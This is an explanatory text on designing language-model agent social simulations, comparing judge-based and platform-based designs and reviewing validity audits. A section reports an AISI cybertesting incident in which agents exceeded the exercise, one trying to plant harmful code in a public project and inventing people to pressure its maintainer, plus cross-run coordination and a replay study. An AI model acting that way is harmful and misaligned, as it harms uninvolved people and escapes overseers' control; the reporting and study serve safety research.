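On the Twitter-like site that Sarangi and colleagues used to study echo chambers, nothing had to rule on whether a post succeeded. An agent wrote it, the software stored it, and other agents could read it. Many simulations work like this, and some experiments even let agents act on real websites. In the market, the possible designs range from a narrator that decides everything to a real shop:

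| Design | What happens when Ana and Ben both want the last lantern |
|---|---|
| Narrator that decides everything | A language model writes who gets the lantern and what each of them sees. |
| Game Master limited by code | A language model describes the scene, but code checks the coins and the stock. |
| Platform with fixed rules | Ana and Ben click "buy" on a simulated shopping site, which sells to whoever orders first. |
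| Direct messages | Ana and Ben write to the stallholder, who is also an agent and picks a buyer. |
| Live system | Ana and Ben order from a real online shop, which charges a real card and posts a real lantern. |

The last three designs are decentralised, so nobody judges the agents' actions case by case. Even a "fully decentralised" design needs rules, such as the shopping site's rule for competing orders or a message system's rule for who receives what. People write these rules beforehand, and software applies them to everyone in the same way.

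Messages are the easiest actions to handle without a Game Master, because sending one completes the action. If Ana writes "I'll give you 8 coins", the stallholder receives the offer and chooses how to respond. But if no code tracks the coins, Ana can write "I've paid" as often as she likes, and the stallholder can only decide whether to believe her. Messages alone are therefore enough for debate or gossip, but trade also needs some kind of ledger.

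### A platform with a million users

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, simulate the social media sites X and Reddit with up to a million agents. Each step has four parts:

1. A timer activates some of the agents. Each agent has a probability of being active in each hour of the day, which can come from a real user's history.
2. A recommender selects the posts each active agent sees. On the simulated X, it combines popular posts from accounts the agent follows with strangers' posts that match its interests.
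3. The agent's language model reads these posts and chooses from up to 21 actions, such as posting, following, muting or doing nothing.
4. A database records the result. If the agent follows somebody new, this affects which posts the recommender selects for it later.

In the formal game's terms, the database serves as the transition rule and the recommender as the observation rules. Neither requires interpreting what an agent meant.

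Fixed rules can still have large effects on who gets heard. The simulated Reddit ranks posts by a "hot score", based on a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here *u* is the number of upvotes, *d* the number of downvotes, *t* the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ a fixed date in December 2005. The sign is +1 if upvotes are ahead, −1 if downvotes are ahead, and 0 if they are equal. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 more upvotes than downvotes ranks the same as one with 10 more that was posted 12.5 hours later.

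Downvotes matter far more. For a post written in late 2026, the time term is about 14,700. Suppose Ana posts an offer for the lantern and Ben downvotes it before anyone else votes. The offer's score is then about −14,700, compared with about +14,700 for a post with a single upvote. Her offer drops to the bottom of the list, where few agents will see it. Persuasive wording doesn't affect this formula, but agents can still manipulate a platform that has no Game Master by timing their votes well.

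To test the simulation's realism, Yang and colleagues recreated 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30% on a standard measure of error. The simulation did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the number of users reached, but its chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues blame their simplified recommender and user profiles. When they removed the recommender, posts spread much less. How far a post travels therefore depends partly on the agents' choices and partly on the platform's rules.

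Another test gave some Reddit comments an initial like, some an initial dislike, and some neither. Comments that started with a like ended with similar scores among agents and people. Those that started with a dislike ended with much lower scores among agents than among people, and Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow the herd more than people do. But if the ranking formula also ranked these comments, one dislike would have hidden them from agents who might have liked them, which could also explain the lower scores. All the agents used Llama 3 8B, an old, small model, so the result may not hold for current models.

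The million-agent run took 24 A100 graphics processors up to a week. It had 60 steps, and each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active in each step. So about 10,000 of the site's million members were active at a time, and roughly 55% would never have been active during the run (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Other projects reach large numbers of agents in different ways. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) describes AgentSociety as a virtual city with real geography, where 10,000 agents take part in an economy, spread information and respond to disasters. Yang and colleagues list AgentTorch at 8.4 million agents, but it uses the language model for types of people, such as an age group, instead of for each individual. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), every interaction goes through a single queue of events. This queue is central to the simulation, but it only puts events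 in order and doesn't determine their outcomes.

The number of agents can affect the findings. When Yang and colleagues posted false claims to 100 agents, an initial like or dislike did not visibly change how much the agents' comments disagreed with them. With 10,000 agents, claims that started with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement. This could mean larger groups behave differently, though a larger sample also makes a small effect easier to detect.

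### Messages between neighbours

In Hyodo's small simulator, agents message each other directly under fixed rules. Twenty agents move around a grid with a café and a library. Two agents can exchange messages only if they are close together and either in the same building or both outside. In the example run, one fire starts in the third step and another in the fifth. The code notifies only agents within 15 squares of the first fire and within 8 squares of the second. The rest have to hear about a fire from another agent.

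By the end of the seventh step, 10 of the 20 agents were near enough to perceive a fire, and the code had delivered 88 messages, counting each recipient separately. The language model behind each agent, rather than the simulator, determines whether a warning is convincing and whether the agent should run, based on the agent's distance from the fire and what its neighbours have written.

Since the code sends each agent only a few numbers and the messages addressed to it, no narrator can leak a private fact. But the run still isn't repeatable, because the program chooses the agents' starting positions and characters at random and its settings don't include a *seed*, the number that would make it choose the same ones again. Hyodo presents the run as a demonstration, not as evidence about how people behave in a fire.

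### An open community of agents

In OASIS, the researchers write the platform's rules and create its users, but on an open platform, anyone can supply the agents. One example is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has more than two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in topic-based forums. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains that they do this through the site's *API*, an interface that lets programs use a service directly.

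In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms on others. Unlike in a scripted scene, no researcher had set up the situation to produce this behaviour.

It is much harder to determine what caused the agents' behaviour. A person can tell an agent on Moltbook what to post, and the post then looks like any other, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) argues that without special methods to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, nobody can know whether the site's discussions of machine consciousness came from the agents or from people who wanted attention. The apparent communities raise the same problem, because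 they might be groups of accounts that one person controls.

Voting on Moltbook is similarly hard to explain. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in the human systems used for comparison. Agents may copy one another's votes, their owners may promote certain posts, or the site may show popular posts to more agents. A researcher could change the ranking in OASIS and run the same week again, but outside researchers can only observe Moltbook.

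The site's security also affects the quality of the data. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed Moltbook database revealed millions of API keys. These keys work like passwords, so anyone who had an agent's key may have been able to post under its name. The paper also cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026. A new owner can change a platform's rules during a study.

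### When the effects are real

An agent with access to the open internet can also reach people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered this in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The agents could also use the open internet, which was then standard in such tests, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

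AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

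If the project and its maintainer had existed only in a simulated world state, the researchers could have deleted the run and started again. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted, but it could not undo the fact that they had read the messages.

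The internet also connected runs that should have been separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. A simulation can start every run from the same saved state, but a live system keeps traces of earlier runs, so the 10 runs can't simply count as 10 independent cases.

AISI is now limiting internet access and adding a monitor that can block actions outside the exercise as they happen. This partly restores the Game Master's role, because the monitor controls whether each action may go ahead, though not what it achieves.

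In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to investigate the behaviour safely. A simulator with no internet access was in effect the Game Master, using information from the original records to produce the response to each of the agent's commands. They resumed the task just before the attack and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

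Adding evidence didn't make the attacks less frequent, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they also added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

It would have been unacceptable to repeat the scene with a real maintainer, changing one piece of information each time. The replay allowed this control but was somewhat less realistic, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it was too aware of being in a simulation. But agents may not treat a live setting as real either. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the real people it was targeting were simulated.

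### Comparing the designs

This table puts the two kinds of Game Master together, because they differ from each other less than from the decentralised designs:

| | Game Master | Platform with fixed rules | Direct messages | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of resolving an action | One or more model calls, unless code rules | A database update | Delivery of a message | Little, but monitoring and clean-up can be expensive |
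| Scale | Best suited to small groups | A million agents in OASIS | 20 agents in Hyodo's example | Two million registered agents on Moltbook |
| Actions nobody planned | Anything an agent can describe | Any text, but only listed actions | Any text | Anything the system allows, including things the experimenter didn't foresee |
| Secret coordination | The experimenter can record it | The experimenter can record it | The experimenter can record it | It may happen where nobody is looking |
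| Repeating a run | Possible, but rulings may vary | Possible, but agents may vary | Possible, but agents may vary | Impossible to do exactly |
| Undoing an action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |

Leaving out the Game Master saves many model calls in a simulation as large as OASIS. In the million-agent run, agents should have been active about 600,000 times. A Game Master that made one model call per ruling would have added at least that many calls, and Concordia's chain of prompts needs several per ruling. In a negotiation between four agents, the extra calls are probably too few to matter.

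A simulation without a Game Master can still have single points of failure. A faulty database or recommender affects every user, just as a biased judge affects every ruling. In OASIS, all the agents also share one language model, so a quirk of that model can look like a trend in society. Faults in code are easier to reproduce than a strange ruling, but somebody has to look for them, as the bug in the river-cleaning game showed.

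Agents on a platform can do less than they can describe in free text. On a simulated shopping site with a message board, Ana could offer to sweep the stall for a week in exchange for the lantern, and the stallholder's agent could accept. But the site has no rule for sweeping, so the stall would never get cleaner and the stallholder couldn't find out whether Ana had kept her word. A Game Master could decide whether she turned up.

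Recording every message doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice secret coordination. The agents in AISI's exercise left their messages to one another in public, but unusual network traffic, not the messages, triggered the alert. In a simulation with a million users, an experimenter can't read everything and has to know what to search for.

A surprising result in a simulation with a Game Master may come from the agents or from the Game Master's rulings. A platform has fixed rules instead of rulings, and these are easier to vary, as when Yang and colleagues removed the recommender. A decentralised design therefore makes causes easier to find, but only if the designer has kept its parts separate. Sarangi and colleagues criticise both OASIS and AgentSociety for tying the agents, the environment and the measurements so closely together that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one choice.

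Sarangi and colleagues' software offers a useful compromise between a simulated platform and a live one. It can connect agents to a server running Mastodon, a real social network program. With a private server, an experimenter would get the rules of a real platform without exposing the public to the agents.

### The experiment nobody in these studies ran

None of these studies ran the same agents with and without a Game Master while keeping everything else the same, though two come close. Sarangi and colleagues compared direct exchange of opinions with their Twitter-like site, but neither version had a judge that ruled on the agents' attempts. AISI's incident and its replay involved the same model, first in a live setting and then in a simulated one. However, the researchers started the replay just before the attack in the most serious case, so its attack rate isn't comparable with the rate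 of 9 in 43 in the original runs.

A direct test would also have to allow for the fact that agents usually lose open-ended action along with the Game Master. A difference in the results could then come from the missing judge or from the shorter list of actions. Three versions of the market would separate the two:

| Version | What agents can attempt | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Buy, sell, offer a price or send a message | Code |
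| B | The same four actions | A language model |
| C | Anything they can describe | The same language model |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of the judge, and comparing B with C would show the effect of open-ended action. The experimenter would need many runs of each version. Comparing an existing platform simulation with an existing Concordia simulation would be much less informative, because it would be like comparing A with C, and the two would probably also differ in their agents, their starting conditions and what each agent could see.

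## Do the results come from the agents or from the set-up?

Suppose a run of the market simulation ends with Ana and Ben buying the last lantern together, and the researcher concludes that people tend to share scarce goods. The same researcher wrote the agents' instructions, decided what each agent would see and wrote the Game Master's prompt. Any of these could have produced the sharing:

| Route | Example in the market | A way to check |
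|---|---|---|
| Instructions that dictate behaviour | Each agent's description adds that people care about fairness. | Remove the sentence, then try its opposite. |
| Observations that give away the hypothesis | Both agents read that the stall belongs to a study of sharing. | Ask a model to guess the purpose from the same text. |
| Rulings that favour one result | The Game Master lets offers to share succeed and makes most other offers fail. | Have another judge, or fixed rules, decide the same attempts. |

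The first two routes don't need a Game Master, so they can also produce a false finding on a platform with fixed rules. The third is the danger Downes-Martin pointed out in wargames.

### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common such problems are. Its researchers audited 576 studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026, that used language-model agents to simulate social behaviour. They checked each study against six principles, whose initials form the name:

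| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another, for example in age or personality. | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to other agents, not to figures the researcher supplies. | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from earlier rounds. | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected result. | 46.7% |
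| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about. | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on a comparison with human data. | 36.1% |

In all, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly met all six. The percentages in the table leave out studies that didn't report enough to judge, so the true rates are probably lower. A study that compared its results only with a mathematical model counts as breaking a principle, even if it did everything else well, so the 91.1% doesn't mean that nine out of ten findings are wrong.

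Two of the six principles, minimal control and unawareness, correspond to the first two routes. None of the six covers a Game Master's rulings, so the audit can't show how often those rulings favour one result.

To judge unawareness, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had to work out what was being simulated and what result to expect, and three models then marked the answers. The six models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases overall, with 84% for strategic games, many of which are textbook classics, and 48% for studies of social cognition.

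The 65.2% rate may not apply to the agents in the original studies, because many of them ran on older models, and a model choosing a move may not think about the hypothesis unless somebody asks. The recognition rate was 50.8% in an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the problem gets worse as models improve. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of papers, and newer models may also have read more of the papers in training.

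The figures for minimal control are less certain. The same six models judged whether anything in the instructions could steer agents towards the behaviour under study. On average they flagged 50.6% of the instructions, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The researchers compared these judgements with human ones on 33 simulations, using *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average kappa was 0.49, and the models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61.

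Much of the disagreement was about personality descriptions. The models often flagged them as steering, while the human coders thought they were needed to make agents differ. A study failed if at least three of the six models flagged it, so a tie counted as a failure. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate of how many studies steer their agents.

### What happened when researchers removed the cues

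The PIMMUR researchers also repeated five published simulations with the suspect features removed. They picked papers that had released their code, broke the minimal-control or unawareness principle, and claimed that their simulations resembled human behaviour. Because the papers were selected this way, the results show what can go wrong but not what share of all findings would fail.

The first was a 2024 simulation of fake news. Thirty agents talked to one another for 20 rounds, and two of them started with a false story. The original prompt told agents that people often have confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs, and told them to behave similarly. With this instruction, 56.1% of the agents believed the story at the end. Without it, 32.8% did, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1). When the researchers reworded the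 prompts, the gap shrank to 16.1 points.

So the instruction produced a large part of the effect, though a third of the agents still came to believe the story without it. In the logs, agents with the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and accepted the story. Agents without it often asked for independent confirmation, and they used basic geography to reject a claim about hurricanes at the equator.

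The second simulation concerned *social balance*, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that groups of three tend towards certain patterns, such as three mutual friends, or two friends with a common enemy. In a later version of the theory, three mutual enemies are also balanced. In the original simulation, each agent was told who liked whom and asked whether its next opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. In the new version, agents with different personalities had to infer these relationships from a group conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

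The researchers also made the changes in stages. Changing the interaction alone had a negligible effect, while varied personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points and hiding the theory lowered it by 26. The experiment therefore doesn't show that letting agents interact freely gives more valid results by itself.

Even the effect of hiding the theory is hard to interpret, because the researchers describe the group conversation as part of the same step. The agents lost both the labels that pointed to Heider's theory and reliable information about who liked whom. An agent that misjudges its companions may fail to balance its relationships even if it tries.

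The third simulation tested herd behaviour with 2,152 multiple-choice questions. The original version told an agent how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, the agent had to work out what its peers thought by talking to them. The odds of an agent abandoning its own answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original. The researchers call the original effect an artefact, but a clear statement that ten others disagree is also stronger evidence than a short conversation, and people may well respond to the two differently too.

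In the fourth, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original had told them to be as accurate as possible, and without that instruction the message changed faster.

The fifth finding, from a simulation of how friendships form, survived. A few agents ended up with very many friends, whether newcomers saw everyone's number of friends or had to get to know the others through conversation. The PIMMUR researchers write that collective effects "often vanish or reverse" under their principles, which fits some of the five cases better than others. Where they name the model used in a reproduction, it is an old one, such as GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B.

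### Recognising an experiment and repeating its result

An agent that recognises an experiment might reproduce the result it has read about. Researchers have argued over whether this happens in the *naming game*, where two agents meet at random and each picks a name from a list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. After many such meetings, a whole population can settle on one name without anyone organising it. In a 2025 experiment, groups of language-model agents did this.

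In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models' training data may have included the game. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement. The agents might therefore have reproduced a pattern from their training data.

The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) that no name on the list is better than another, so an agent can't choose one just from knowing the game. The models also mistook the game for one against a single partner, in which they should keep repeating any name that had worked. If agents had followed this strategy rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never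 have agreed. A small group of agents that always used another name could also overturn an established one. If the other agents had merely been following a script of agreement, they should have kept the old name.

These are good reasons to think that the agents responded to one another, but their training may also have influenced them. A more direct test is to change the game so that the familiar result no longer benefits the agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 small, freely available models.

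In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting, so it would earn more by rejecting any lower offer. Only the one model trained to reason did so reliably. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, apparently repeating the human pattern from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern.

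Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. So if a model recognises an experiment, that is a warning sign but not proof that the result came from memory. A researcher who can change the payoffs will learn more by doing so than by asking the model what it knows.

### Rules that favour one result

Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is to a rule of the naming game. After a match, both agents drop every name except the one that matched, which makes later matches on that name more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is standard, including in research with people. They add that it can even delay general agreement, because pairs that have settled on different names have to give them up.

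Everyone in this dispute can read the rule, so anyone can change it and rerun the game. A language model's biases as Game Master are harder to find. If the model tends to let negotiations succeed, the agents will seem good at compromise. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one model writing both sides similarly reached far more deals than separate agents did. None of the studies in this section measures how often a Game Master favours the result its designer expects.

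Even a minor technical rule can mislead a careful researcher. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, the agents running on each of six models agreed on a name at the earliest point the software could detect agreement. In the five cases with full records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 meetings. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents had recalled a convention instead of negotiating one.

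But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the code replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The same five models needed 75 to 129 meetings, up from 50. This time they had to negotiate, but they still settled on a shared name, so a common preference for certain names also contributed to the result.

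A Game Master also needs a rule for unclear replies. If Ben answers an offer with "Well, I suppose it's a nice lantern" and the code counts this as acceptance, the agents will look more agreeable than they are. The researcher should report how often the rule applied and check whether the finding changes when the code counts such replies as refusals.

### Small changes with large effects

A set-up can determine a result even when it doesn't favour any particular result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed details that most researchers would consider unimportant. Their first test was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

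Every agent had the same strategic character, described either in prose, as a bullet list or as a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet list. The table shows the largest difference that each kind of change made to the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
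|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's rules | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The two descriptions differed slightly in content. The prose version describes the agent as "focused on maximizing" its payoff, while the list gives a series of commands and ends with "Stay strategic and competitive". Some of the effect may therefore come from emphasis rather than bullet points. The code also counted a reply as defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, so if the list led to more unreadable replies, cooperation would have fallen without any agent choosing to defect. But few readers of a paper would expect such details to decide whether its agents cooperate.

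Ye and colleagues then tested whether interaction increases or reduces this sensitivity by having each model play against four scripted opponents, such as one that always defects and one that copies the other player's last move. Against these opponents, switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average, compared with 75.2 against a copy of itself. Interaction also increased the effect by 46.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

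Amplification makes sense in a game where players can retaliate. Two agents that start by cooperating have little reason to stop, while one early defection can lead to several more. A scripted player that always defects gives an agent little reason to cooperate, whatever its description looks like. But interaction doesn't always amplify differences, as the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show. A researcher therefore can't judge how fragile a simulation is by testing one agent alone.

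The second test was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on the regulation of AI. When the descriptions given to GPT-5.2 agents were switched between prose and bullet lists, the agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. Agents with prose descriptions interacted more with agents they disagreed with, which weakened the echo chamber. Counting only posts and replies would not have revealed this difference.

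It can be reasonable for results to depend on the set-up. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the echo chamber grew stronger when the starting network was more clustered by opinion. That is a finding about networks, since people's connections should affect whom they talk to. If a finding depends on the use of bullet points, it is only about the software. Yet on the same measure of like-minded interaction, changing the format made a larger difference for GPT-5.2 (0.194) than changing the network (0.145).

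The two papers report conflicting results for some other settings. For GPT-5.2, the earlier paper found that showing agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, but that how often agents were active made no significant difference. The later paper found the opposite. The results of a single robustness check may therefore not replicate.

Most changes in how information is presented have little effect on the results. Bin Tareaf found a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons where the agents received the same information in a different form, and in 56 of 111 where the content or design changed. But one change in presentation, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

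### What a constrained simulation can show

Laboratory experiments constrain people too. Participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma have two choices, can't leave to consult a friend, and receive payoffs the experimenter made up. They may also guess what the experiment is testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study of hypnosis in which the expected effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. It also cites a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to behave as economic theory predicts.

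Human research has ways of dealing with this, such as hiding the hypothesis and repeating the study elsewhere. In answer to the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to its design, Ye and colleagues argue that other fields have developed routine checks for their own weaknesses and that simulations with language models need some too.

A model's purpose can even be to show what a constraint produces. Wu and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's classic model of segregation. Schelling gave simulated residents a simple preference about their neighbours and showed that this could be enough to produce separate neighbourhoods. The model doesn't reproduce any real town, and nobody would object that Schelling had programmed the preference.

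The fake-news simulation can be read in the same way. The instruction ruins the experiment if the question is whether agents spontaneously develop confirmation bias. But if the question is how much confirmation bias helps a false story spread, the instruction is the treatment, the version without it is the control, and the comparison of 56.1% with 32.8% is the result. The PIMMUR researchers' rules allow a study to program a human trait into its agents to investigate that trait's effect. The attitude-change experiments in Concordia, which built psychological theories into the agents' reasoning, are defensible for the same reason.

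So much of the dispute over validity is about what researchers claim from the simulations rather than the simulations themselves. A run can support the claim that a mechanism is sufficient under certain conditions without supporting the claim that people behave that way. The PIMMUR principles don't apply to studies of how AI systems behave as a group, because those studies make no claim about people.

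A familiar-looking result isn't enough to support even the modest claim. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a phenomenon from explaining it. It quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers correctly although most people don't multiply that way. To explain a phenomenon, a researcher has to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which causes in the world, and why that correspondence is plausible. This is difficult with a language model, because the model may produce the right pattern by drawing on text that describes it.

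*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) therefore recommends changing the proposed cause and measuring the effect, then repeating the test with other models and wordings. The study files Sarangi and colleagues designed suit this kind of test. In the market, a researcher who thinks scarcity makes buyers hostile should vary the number of lanterns. If buyers are more hostile when there are fewer lanterns, and this holds across several models, several phrasings and more than one judge, the set-up is less likely to explain the result.

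### What human data would add

These checks show whether a finding is stable, but a stable finding can still be wrong about people. In the social-balance simulation, the PIMMUR researchers removed cues that real people wouldn't have had. They didn't compare either version with real groups of three, so their results don't show whether 34.4% or 60.7% is closer to human behaviour.

Some comparisons with people are encouraging. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 test of 70 experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. In another study, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues conclude that simulations are already useful for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters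 more than avoiding false alarms.

But these studies predict how individuals respond, whereas a simulation with a Game Master is about what happens between them. Bin Tareaf compared the two in a game where four players repeatedly choose how much to put into a common pool. People start by giving about half of their money and give less over time. In the first round, eight of 11 models were close to the human average. By the tenth, none was, and seven of the 11 were giving more than at the start. Allowing players to punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared. Larger models may do better than these small ones, but a match in the first round is clearly not enough to show that a model will behave like people in later rounds.

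Averages can also hide a lack of variety. In one game, players request between 11 and 20 points and get a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Anthis and colleagues report that language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked whether agents varied as much as people. Variety matters in a market because a few stubborn or reckless buyers can change everyone's prices.

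The human results need checking as well, since a simulation that reproduces a false finding isn't realistic. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) runs agents through the procedures of 12 published studies, chosen using later, independent evidence for their effects. Another safeguard is to predict something new. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) starts with the simplest agents, adds a mental process only when they fail to match human data, and then uses the agents to predict behaviour in new situations. Researchers can then test those predictions in a new experiment with people, whose results they can't have tuned the agents to fit.

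With a Game Master, the researcher also has to compare the agents' attempts and the Game Master's rulings with human data separately. Suppose half of all real customers haggle and 40% of those get a discount, so 20% of all customers get one. In the simulation, only a quarter of the agents haggle, but the Game Master lets 80% of them succeed. The result is again 20%, although the agents haggle too rarely and the Game Master grants discounts too often. If the researcher then used agents that haggled as often as real customers, the simulation would predict discounts for 40% of customers, twice the real figure.
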